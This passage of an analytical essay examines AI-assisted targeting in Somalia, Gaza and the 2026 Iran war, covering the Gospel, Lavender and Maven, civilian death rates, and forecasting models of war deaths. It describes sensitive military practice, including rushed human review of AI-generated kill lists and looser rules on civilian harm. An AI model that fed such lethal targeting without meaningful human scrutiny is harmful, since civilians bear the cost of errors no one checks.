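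Official records are not enough to extend that comparison to the present. According to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November but has not published casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm since 2025.

### Gaza

Israeli officers had complained after earlier wars in Gaza that the air force ran out of targets within weeks. The system known in English as the Gospel was meant to fix this. It uses surveillance data to recommend buildings and other structures for attack, and human analysts decide which recommendations to pass on. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that during the war of May 2021 the new system produced 100 in a day, half of which the air force attacked.

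Lavender identifies people as possible targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation of it based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely almost every person in Gaza was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked 37,000 people. One officer said the number changed all the time because it depended on the military's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

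The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers could treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The officers also described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a marked man entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. Sometimes the bomb fell hours after the alert, when he had already left.

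The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that ranks people may officially be only an aid to analysts, but the officers complained that analysts under pressure stopped checking.

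The New York Times reported in December 2024 that within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked up to 20 civilian deaths each. In earlier wars, strikes that endangered more than a few civilians had usually needed approval from senior commanders. The new limit also applied to strikes on ordinary fighters, whom Israel had rarely bombed in their homes before. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine gave a similar limit of 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said that it was over 100 for some senior Hamas commanders. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the attack but said that its forces had followed the law.

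A simple model shows how much each factor mattered for a single strike. Let p be the chance that the person named on the list really is a fighter, and let c be the average number of bystanders the bomb kills. If the bomb always kills the person it is aimed at, then

civilian deaths per strike = (1 − p) + c

If Lavender was 90 percent accurate, as reported, and each strike killed an average of 5 bystanders, a quarter of the maximum the order allowed, the average civilian toll was 5.1 per strike. Perfect identification would have lowered it to 5.0, while a limit of zero bystanders would have lowered it to 0.1, even with the same faulty list. A more accurate program would therefore have saved very few lives per strike under orders like those of October 2023. The model leaves out strikes on homes that the target had already left, where everyone killed was a bystander and the attacker gained nothing.

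Israel had become much better at finding targets, but its choice of weapons also increased the number of bystanders killed. Officers told +972 Magazine that the air force used unguided bombs, which are less accurate, against junior militants to save the guided ones. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", one of them said. An American intelligence assessment leaked in December 2023 found that 40 to 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided.

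Israel had the Gospel in 2021 and 2023 but not in 2014, so comparing the three wars helps to separate the effects of the software from those of the orders. +972 Magazine collected the military's figures for targets attacked. The death counts come from the UN and Gaza's health ministry, and include fighters.

| War | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day | Palestinians killed | Deaths per target |
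|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 | 2,251 | 0.36–0.43 |
| May 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 | about 260 | 0.17 |
| October–November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 | about 11,000 | 0.73 |

From 2014 to 2021, targets per day in Gaza rose only a little and deaths per target fell by more than half. The protective view predicts this pattern, but Israel also invaded on the ground and shelled heavily in 2014, and did neither on that scale in 2021. From 2021 to 2023, targets per day tripled and deaths per target rose fourfold. Most of the increase in deaths in Somalia came from more strikes, whereas more than half of the increase in Gaza came from more deaths per target. New orders explain that rise in deaths per target much better than new software does.

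The figures are rough. Israeli ground forces entered Gaza in late October 2023, and some of the 11,000 deaths were from shells, tank fire or Palestinian rockets that fell short. The Israeli military decides what counts as one target and may have dropped several bombs on each. In the first five days of the war, it dropped 6,000 bombs on 2,687 targets.

The software's contribution to the rise in volume is less clear. At the rate Kochavi described, the Gospel would have produced 3,500 targets in 35 days, not 15,000. The program may have become faster. The air force also had a stock of targets from before the war, so much of the bombing in the first days would probably have happened without new ones. Nearly half of the 2,687 targets, 1,329, were what the military calls power targets, which include high-rise buildings. Former officers said the strikes on them were meant to put pressure on Hamas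 through the population. An air force with that purpose doesn't need good target lists, and without any it could have bombed whole districts, as Bomber Command did.

Lavender's list probably mattered more as the weeks went on. The order to attack fighters of every rank at home required tens of thousands of names and addresses, which human analysts could not have supplied quickly. The air force would have had little use for a list of 37,000 names without that order, but it would also have attacked fewer homes without the list, unless commanders had accepted even weaker evidence. Officers also described constant pressure from above for more targets, and lowering the threshold for the list was the quickest way to supply them.

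The military later tightened some rules. From November 2023 it halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat, according to the Times, but the limits were still much looser than before the war.

The best evidence of the overall result is a classified Israeli military intelligence database of fighters in Gaza, which the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on in August 2025. As of May 2025 it listed 47,653 members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If the 8,900 were the only fighters among the dead, 83 percent of those killed were civilians.

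The true civilian share was probably somewhat lower, because the database counts only fighters whom Israel could name. It would leave out new recruits, members of smaller groups and men whose bodies nobody identified. By early 2025, Israeli commanders had claimed to have killed almost 20,000 fighters, which would make the civilian share about 62 percent. However, the ministry's total omitted thousands of bodies under rubble, and counting them could raise the share. The military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not say which ones.

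Even the lowest of these shares is far higher than it would be if a force attacked only the people on an accurate list. The shares cover all violent deaths, including those in ground fighting, so they do not measure the effect of Lavender alone. They leave out most deaths from hunger or untreated illness under the Israeli blockade, which had nothing to do with either program.

### Iran, 2026

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026, alongside Israel's, and was the first large air war in which Maven was part of the normal process from the start. By one account, Maven supported 13,500 strikes, close to the 12,798 attacks that the rights group HRANA recorded in the whole war. If both numbers are about right, the US made hardly any strikes without Maven, so there is no comparison group.

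Dorsey and Moffett cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths. If that number covers the same period as HRANA's list, the war killed about one civilian for every 7.5 attacks, or one for every 3.7 incidents. The first rate is somewhat lower than in the 2025 American campaign in Yemen, which killed about one civilian for every five strikes. But the Iranian figures combine Israeli and American strikes, and many of the targets were missile launchers, air defenses and ships, some of them far from houses, so the comparison can't show whether AI raised or lowered the rate.

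A single missile strike, which destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, accounts for nearly a tenth of those deaths. Iranian officials gave different totals for the dead. According to Amnesty International (2026), the judiciary's news agency announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. Iranian state media later reported 168 deaths, and officials told The New York Times there were at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

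The US military's preliminary inquiry attributed the strike on the school to the outdated Defense Intelligence Agency listing, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, some of whom knew how the military used AI in the war, and its account also points to an error on the target list (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The UN mission reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the naval base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

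The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House rejected the report, and the State Department gave it no credibility. In May, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry linked the strike to an American missile. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported, citing CNN, that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. Stewart and Ali report that lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon publish its findings.

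Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose the school. The bad data was in an intelligence database kept by people, and a similar mistake led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The strike came in the first hour of the war, so the target was almost certainly on a list that planners had prepared before the war. If so, the frantic pace of the first day can't explain why nobody noticed the error.

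Pace could still have mattered during the planning, if a force that expects to attack 1,000 targets in a day has to prepare far more of them than before with the same number of people. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to a person who described the procedure to The Intercept, that means checking the target against other intelligence and looking at the site and the civilians around it as close to real time as possible. For the school, a recent satellite image showing a fence and a playground might have been enough. Software that flags changes in such images is among the more mature tools Airwars describes. Either nobody ran such a check on the school, or the result did not reach anyone who acted on it.

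The United States had also cut its civilian-harm staff. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analyzing the risks more deeply. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025, months before the war, and that it also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, went from ten people to one.

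If such a team had ten eight-hour days to review 1,000 planned targets, ten people could spend 48 minutes on each target, while one person could spend less than five. Other officers also check targets, so actual review times would differ, but the example illustrates how much staffing affects the scrutiny each target can get. Former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They had worked on those policies and had an interest in saying so, but the cuts are well documented.

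As in Somalia in 2017, the rules became looser a few months before the software's largest test, and nobody outside the Pentagon can separate the effect of the looser rules from that of the software. Doing so would require the Pentagon to say which strikes began with a Maven detection, how long officers spent on each, and how often those strikes and the others hit the wrong target. It rarely discloses even whether a given strike involved AI.

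Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The officers' account of 20-second checks in Gaza, if accurate, gives some support to that warning. The Minab strike supports it less directly, because the people who approved the strike could have had plenty of time and still trusted a database entry that was ten years out of date.

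Software is now also used to help count the dead. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and built an AI assistant to speed up the work of the remaining staff. If an assistant had drawn on the same intelligence records as the planners, it would have found the Minab school listed as part of a naval base.

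## What the record implies for forecasts about AI

In June 2023, four months before the war in Gaza began, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that AI would reduce death rates in war. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* blamed wartime deaths partly on leaders who make bad decisions under pressure and with little information. It argued that AI advisers would help them choose better tactics, "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Andreessen's firm had a financial interest in AI, having backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023 (TIME, 2023).

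A decision that is better for one side is often deadlier for the other. An AI adviser that spots a gap in the enemy's line may save some of the attacker's soldiers and help to kill thousands of defenders. Andreessen's reasoning applies best to deaths that nobody wants, such as those caused by a strike on the wrong building.

### Predictions so far

Official claims are narrower. The Pentagon argues that running the targeting process through one system improves accuracy and reduces civilian casualties, according to *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes, raising questions of accountability* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the Iran campaign, stressed speed instead, telling reporters that AI helped his staff make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (GZERO Media, *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, 2026). The Pentagon has not published the strike-by-strike figures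 needed to test either claim.

Other forecasters expect more killing. In an excerpt from his book, *Beast in the Machine* (Dougherty 2026), George Dougherty, an Air Force colonel, argues that weapons become 100 to 1,000 times as lethal when one shot does the work of hundreds. He expects many firefights to last a few minutes, or even seconds. He starts from Trevor Dupuy's index, which rates a Second World War machine gun as 382 times as lethal as a Napoleonic musket. But Dupuy found that armies spread out as weapons improved, and Dougherty expects them to disperse and hide again, so his estimate applies to a force that does not adapt.

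Dougherty quotes an older forecast that has not come true. In 1995 General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, said that air forces with precise weapons might be able to attack 1,500 targets in the first hour of a war. In 2026, 31 years later and with AI, American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to the military's count in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026). That is about 42 an hour, or one thirty-sixth of Fogleman's rate.

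Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* makes an economic case for worry. The organization, which advises donors, had earlier cited Anthony Aguirre's estimate that AI could reduce the cost of killing someone in war to below $400, and it puts the cost for Ukraine's drones at about $1,000 per Russian soldier. The $1,000 figure looks low, because Ukraine's own figures imply up to seven drones for each Russian killed or wounded, which comes to a few thousand dollars at several hundred dollars per drone.

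The exact price per death matters less than it seems. At $1,000 a death, killing 100,000 people would cost $100 million, not much more than an F-35 fighter. Governments at war can already afford that, so the limit on killing must be the difficulty of finding the victims and getting past their defenses.

Surveys and forecasting sites have covered AI and violence, but not total deaths in war. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has several narrower questions, including one from 2025 about autonomous weapons in the G-20 countries and one about a clash between the United States and China on the page *Will a new war or a substantial escalation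 to a previous war* (2025).

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven event kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050? | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Will an AI catastrophe kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100? | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Will small autonomous weapons kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035? | Metaculus 80% in October 2025, 75% in 2026 |
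| When will a G-20 country field fully autonomous lethal weapons? | Metaculus median May 2031 |
| Will clashes between the US and China kill at least 100 people before 2050? | Metaculus 49% |

The first question has little bearing on war, because forecasters thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were likelier causes than military systems. Only 17 people had answered the question about G-20 countries by August 2025, and they may have expected the event too late. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Russia, a G-20 member, attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with a group of drones that flew beyond their operators' control and used AI to look for fuel canisters. One went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Forecasters have also expected events too early. Founders Pledge cited a Metaculus forecast about whether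 an autonomous weapon would carry out an assassination by 2025, and none did.

### The break-even rule

Direct civilian deaths are strike volume multiplied by harm per strike, so a forecast of falling deaths has to include a forecast of both:

deaths after ÷ deaths before = (strikes after ÷ strikes before) × (harm per strike after ÷ harm per strike before)

If a force makes v times as many strikes, total deaths fall only if deaths per strike fall by more than 1 − 1/v, which is half when strikes double and three quarters when they quadruple. The table starts from a force that makes 1,000 strikes and kills one civilian in each.

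| Case | Strikes | Civilian deaths per strike | Direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harm halves, strikes rise by half | 1,500 | 0.5 | 750 |
| Harm halves, strikes quadruple | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Harm falls by nine tenths, strikes rise tenfold | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

In some campaigns, such as the one in Pakistan under Obama, the number of strikes rose by a larger factor than harm per strike fell, and more civilians died.

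The rule also limits what a single protective tool can do. Suppose misidentification causes 40 percent of civilian deaths and software eliminates it. Civilian deaths per strike would then fall by 40 percent, which would offset an increase in strikes of about two thirds but not a doubling. To keep total civilian deaths from rising, a force that doubled its strikes would also have to reduce deaths among bystanders near real targets, and those depend largely on how many deaths commanders accept.

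A rise in indirect deaths can outweigh a fall in direct deaths. If a war kills 1,000 civilians directly and 5,000 through disease and hunger, halving the direct deaths saves 500 people, but a 10 percent rise in indirect deaths kills 500 more. An attacker who uses the improved accuracy to hit power stations could easily cause a rise of that size.

### Which attacker, and under what orders

The extra strikes that AI makes possible are unlikely to resemble the old ones, and what they hit depends on the attacker's intent. Suppose software halves the harm from those 1,000 strikes, saving 500 lives, and then finds another 1,000 targets. If the orders confine the new strikes to missile launchers in open country, and one strike in ten kills a civilian, total civilian deaths fall from 1,000 to 600. With equally accurate software, the total rises to 3,500 if the orders instead allow the force to bomb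 junior fighters at home and each strike kills three bystanders.

A forecast for one attacker under known rules therefore differs from a forecast for war in general. In a hypothetical set of ten wars, the attackers in nine try to spare civilians and kill 1,000 each, while the attacker in the tenth wants to punish the population and kills 50,000. If AI halves the deaths in the nine wars and raises them by a fifth in the tenth, total deaths rise from 59,000 to 64,500 even though most of the wars become less deadly. Because a few huge wars account for most deaths, the total depends mainly on what AI does in those wars, and forecasts based on careful militaries will miss that effect.

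Knowing which country is attacking isn't always enough to forecast how many people its strikes will kill. Between the Biden and Trump campaigns against the Houthis, deaths per American strike rose by up to eleven times on one count and nearly forty on another, though the arsenal was much the same. Few effects claimed for software are as large. A forecaster who knew everything about the weapons in 2024, but not who would win the presidential election, would have been badly wrong about 2025.

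Rules about AI itself might narrow the range. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) argues that militaries should write their own rules, because relying too heavily on AI leads to strikes on the wrong targets. It also argues that a binding international framework is unlikely in the short term. Metaculus users give a 5 percent chance that the United States will sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. For now, forecasts should assume that each government sets its own limits and can drop them during a war.

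### Are earlier jumps a fair guide?

Radio aids and guided bombs mainly helped crews hit targets, whereas AI mainly helps armies find and sort targets and handle more of them. If poor aim was what limited killing in the past, the record shows what happens when that limit is removed, but it may not show what happens when the limit on finding people is removed too.

The difference is partly one of labor. In the past, some people were protected because nobody had time to look for them. Dougherty cites the US director of national intelligence, who said in 2019 that if trends continued, American agencies would need more than 8 million people to analyze images. No government could hire that many, so most of what its cameras recorded went unexamined. Dutch clerks spent decades building registers that software could now approximate from phone records.

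Killers have also needed helpers, who can refuse. One estimate of radio's influence on the genocide in Rwanda implies that roughly half a million people took part. An army of machines needs far fewer people. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) applies this to occupation and to repression at home. Occupying a country takes a great many soldiers, which is one reason conquest became unattractive in the later twentieth century, and machines that patrol streets could make occupation easier again. A government that can coerce its population with machines also has less need to keep its loyalty. Gartzke calls this last argument highly speculative.

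The record gives only weak evidence that refusal saves many lives. No Dutch registry official protested against registering Jews, and Russian drone operators in Kherson chased cyclists. But the record covers only killings that leaders ordered and people carried out. A ruler who expected the army to refuse may never have given the order, and casualty data would not show that restraint. If such cases were common, the record would understate the danger of replacing soldiers with machines. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, raised a related concern at the UN Security Council in November 2026, saying that no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

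There is also a good case for treating AI like earlier advances in finding targets. Radar and drones also helped militaries find targets, but each time something else limited attacks, such as the supply of bombs, the weather or the number of staff. In Gaza, software increased the number of targets the Israeli military produced per day more than 700-fold, by Kochavi's figures, but the number it attacked per day only about tripled between the wars of 2021 and 2023. Founders Pledge's statement that Israel identified and struck targets "hundreds of times faster than ever before" fits the increase in targets produced but not the increase in targets attacked.

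Military organizations also change more slowly than their equipment. Anthony King, in the 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, complains that writers have "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored how armies organize themselves around it, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). The National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield*, a 2021 American study of warfare up to 2040, notes that many new weapons were acclaimed but had little effect, while some, such as gunpowder, had profound effects, and that it is notoriously difficult to pick the important ones in advance.

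Past gains in targeting capacity are probably a good guide to what a force like the American or Israeli military will do with AI, because its orders and its stock of bombs will still limit it. They are a poorer guide to governments that have wanted to kill or control large numbers of people but lacked the staff to do it. The closest precedent for those governments is the Dutch register, which helped people who already intended mass murder.

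### Does automation make war easier to choose?

The break-even rule takes the war as given, but AI could also change how many wars there are. Gartzke's main argument is about this, and it starts from the idea that countries usually settle disputes because fighting is expensive. The standard version comes from the political scientist James Fearon. Two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. State A thinks it would win a war with probability p, while state B thinks A's chance is q. Fighting would cost them a and b. A will accept any deal worth at least p − a, and B will concede up to q + b, so a deal is possible only if

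p − q ≤ a + b

Suppose country A rates its chances of winning a war at 60 percent and country B rates A's chances at 40 percent, a gap of 0.2. If war would cost each side 0.15, the total cost of 0.3 exceeds the gap and they can settle. If machines cut the cost to 0.05 each, the total of 0.1 is smaller than the gap and no deal satisfies both, so the same disagreement now leads to war even though neither side has become more aggressive.

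AI could also narrow the gap between p and q if it advised both governments well enough that they reached similar estimates of who would win. That would be a better argument for Andreessen's prediction than the one about tactics. New weapons untested in a major war would widen the gap. The National Intelligence Council points out that for centuries leaders have started wars in the mistaken belief that they had an edge.

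Gartzke expects automated wars to be frequent, small and hard to end. A government that risks only machines shows its enemy little about how much it cares, and an enemy that loses only machines can refuse to give in and build more. In 1991, about five and a half weeks of bombing did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait, and a ground attack followed. With few soldiers to kill, both sides would turn to killing civilians, because governments concede when they lose people. Gartzke recalls that the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu in 1993 led President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia.

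The evidence for the first step is thin. American drone strikes in Pakistan fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2015, even as drones became more plentiful. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at the RAND graduate school, surveyed Russians about a proposed military intervention and found that using robots had no significant effect on their support for it. Moral arguments had the most influence. But the survey doesn't show what the Kremlin would decide, and a leader may worry more about losing money or equipment than popularity.

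A RAND study of July 2025 concluded that AI's net effect "may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability" (*Militaries are going autonomous, but will AI lead to new wars?*). Four RAND researchers also examined six ways in which AI could cause a major war, including shifts in the balance of power, and thought none of them likely, according to RAND's summary. Gartzke mostly predicts small conflicts, which is compatible with RAND's forecast, but the two differ on how often small conflicts grow into large ones. Gartzke fears that leaders will use skirmishes between machines to test each other's resolve, and a single escalation into a great-power war could kill more people than all the skirmishes.

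The prediction about civilians fits Ukraine only in part. Russia has attacked Ukrainian power stations and used drones to hunt people in Kherson. But Gartzke's mechanism requires an empty battlefield, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers on both sides have remained within reach in the war with the most drones in history. Gartzke also assumes that countries automate because they can't bear losses, whereas Russia has kept fighting despite very heavy casualties. The theory better fits US operations in Yemen or Somalia, where American personnel were rarely at risk.

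### Who wins, and how long it takes

AI will also affect how many people die in wars by influencing who wins. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examines four contests that AI could tilt: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyberattack against cyberdefense. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's example in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 high-quality autonomous jets, each able to kill nine enemies for every loss.

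The arithmetic matches a law that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. When every aircraft can fire at every enemy, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. If the aircraft instead fight one-on-one, the numbers are not squared, and the jets win easily with a strength of 2,700 against 950. The result therefore depends on whether the cheap drones can find the jets and attack them together, which is the kind of problem AI might solve.

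Nobody dies in that battle, but the war isn't over. If numbers decide the war, both sides will try to replace their losses faster than the enemy can, and factories will become the most valuable targets. Gartzke predicts this too. Factories have workers and stand in cities, and Allied planners in the 1940s went from justifying attacks on factories to justifying attacks on the homes around them.

Forecasters disagree about how long wars will last. Dougherty thinks the first salvo could settle a campaign, which would make surprise attack "a dangerous temptation". The National Intelligence Council expects wars that may be "extraordinarily violent from the outset, yet also protracted and inconclusive", and says a country hit by a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor might give up or might fight on whatever its losses. Better ways of finding targets have so far favored a longer war in Ukraine, where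 drones spot any troops that gather for an attack and both armies have dug in. A large gap in targeting capacity between the two sides would favor a shorter war.

Short wars usually kill fewer people, and if Downes is right, they also end before a government becomes desperate enough to attack civilians. A war's length can easily affect the death toll more than accuracy does. If AI halves the number of people killed each day but the war lasts three times as long, total deaths rise by half.

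### Data that would change a forecast

The most useful evidence would come from comparing strikes that began with software and strikes that did not, and it already exists if militaries recorded which were which. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI to find targets, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes. Without that information, nobody can make the comparison.

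The comparison would not need many strikes. Suppose one strike in five harms civilians without AI and one in ten with it. With about 200 strikes of each kind, the usual statistical test would detect the difference four times out of five. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, it would take about 4,700 of each. By the White House's count, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). That would be enough for either test if analysts had found a good share of the targets without software. The two groups would also need to have similar targets and orders, and someone outside the military would have to count the dead.

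Records of where each target came from would also help. Evidence that software supplied a large share of the targets late in a campaign, and that these were less important people in more crowded places, would favor the expansion forecast. If targeting instead slowed once planners had worked through their prewar lists, that would favor the protective forecast. If harm per strike differed tenfold between forces with the same software, depending on their orders, forecasters should study political and military leadership more than computer vision.

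Records of how often officers reject a proposed target or operators decline to fire would help with the harder question about mass killing, but few armies publish them. If a force removed those officers and operators and the share of proposed targets that were struck then jumped, the increase would be the first direct measure of how many deaths human reluctance had been preventing.

Forecasting sites could also ask more precise questions. A question about total deaths has to name its source, because Vision of Humanity (2026) reports more than 181,000 conflict deaths in 2025 and the Uppsala program reports about 244,600. That gap is larger than most of the effects people expect AI to have in a single year. A narrower count would be easier to forecast and to learn from. For example, UN monitors already count the civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine. Forecasters could predict next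 year's count twice, once assuming the fighting continues and once assuming a ceasefire, and find out within months whether they understood what drives it.
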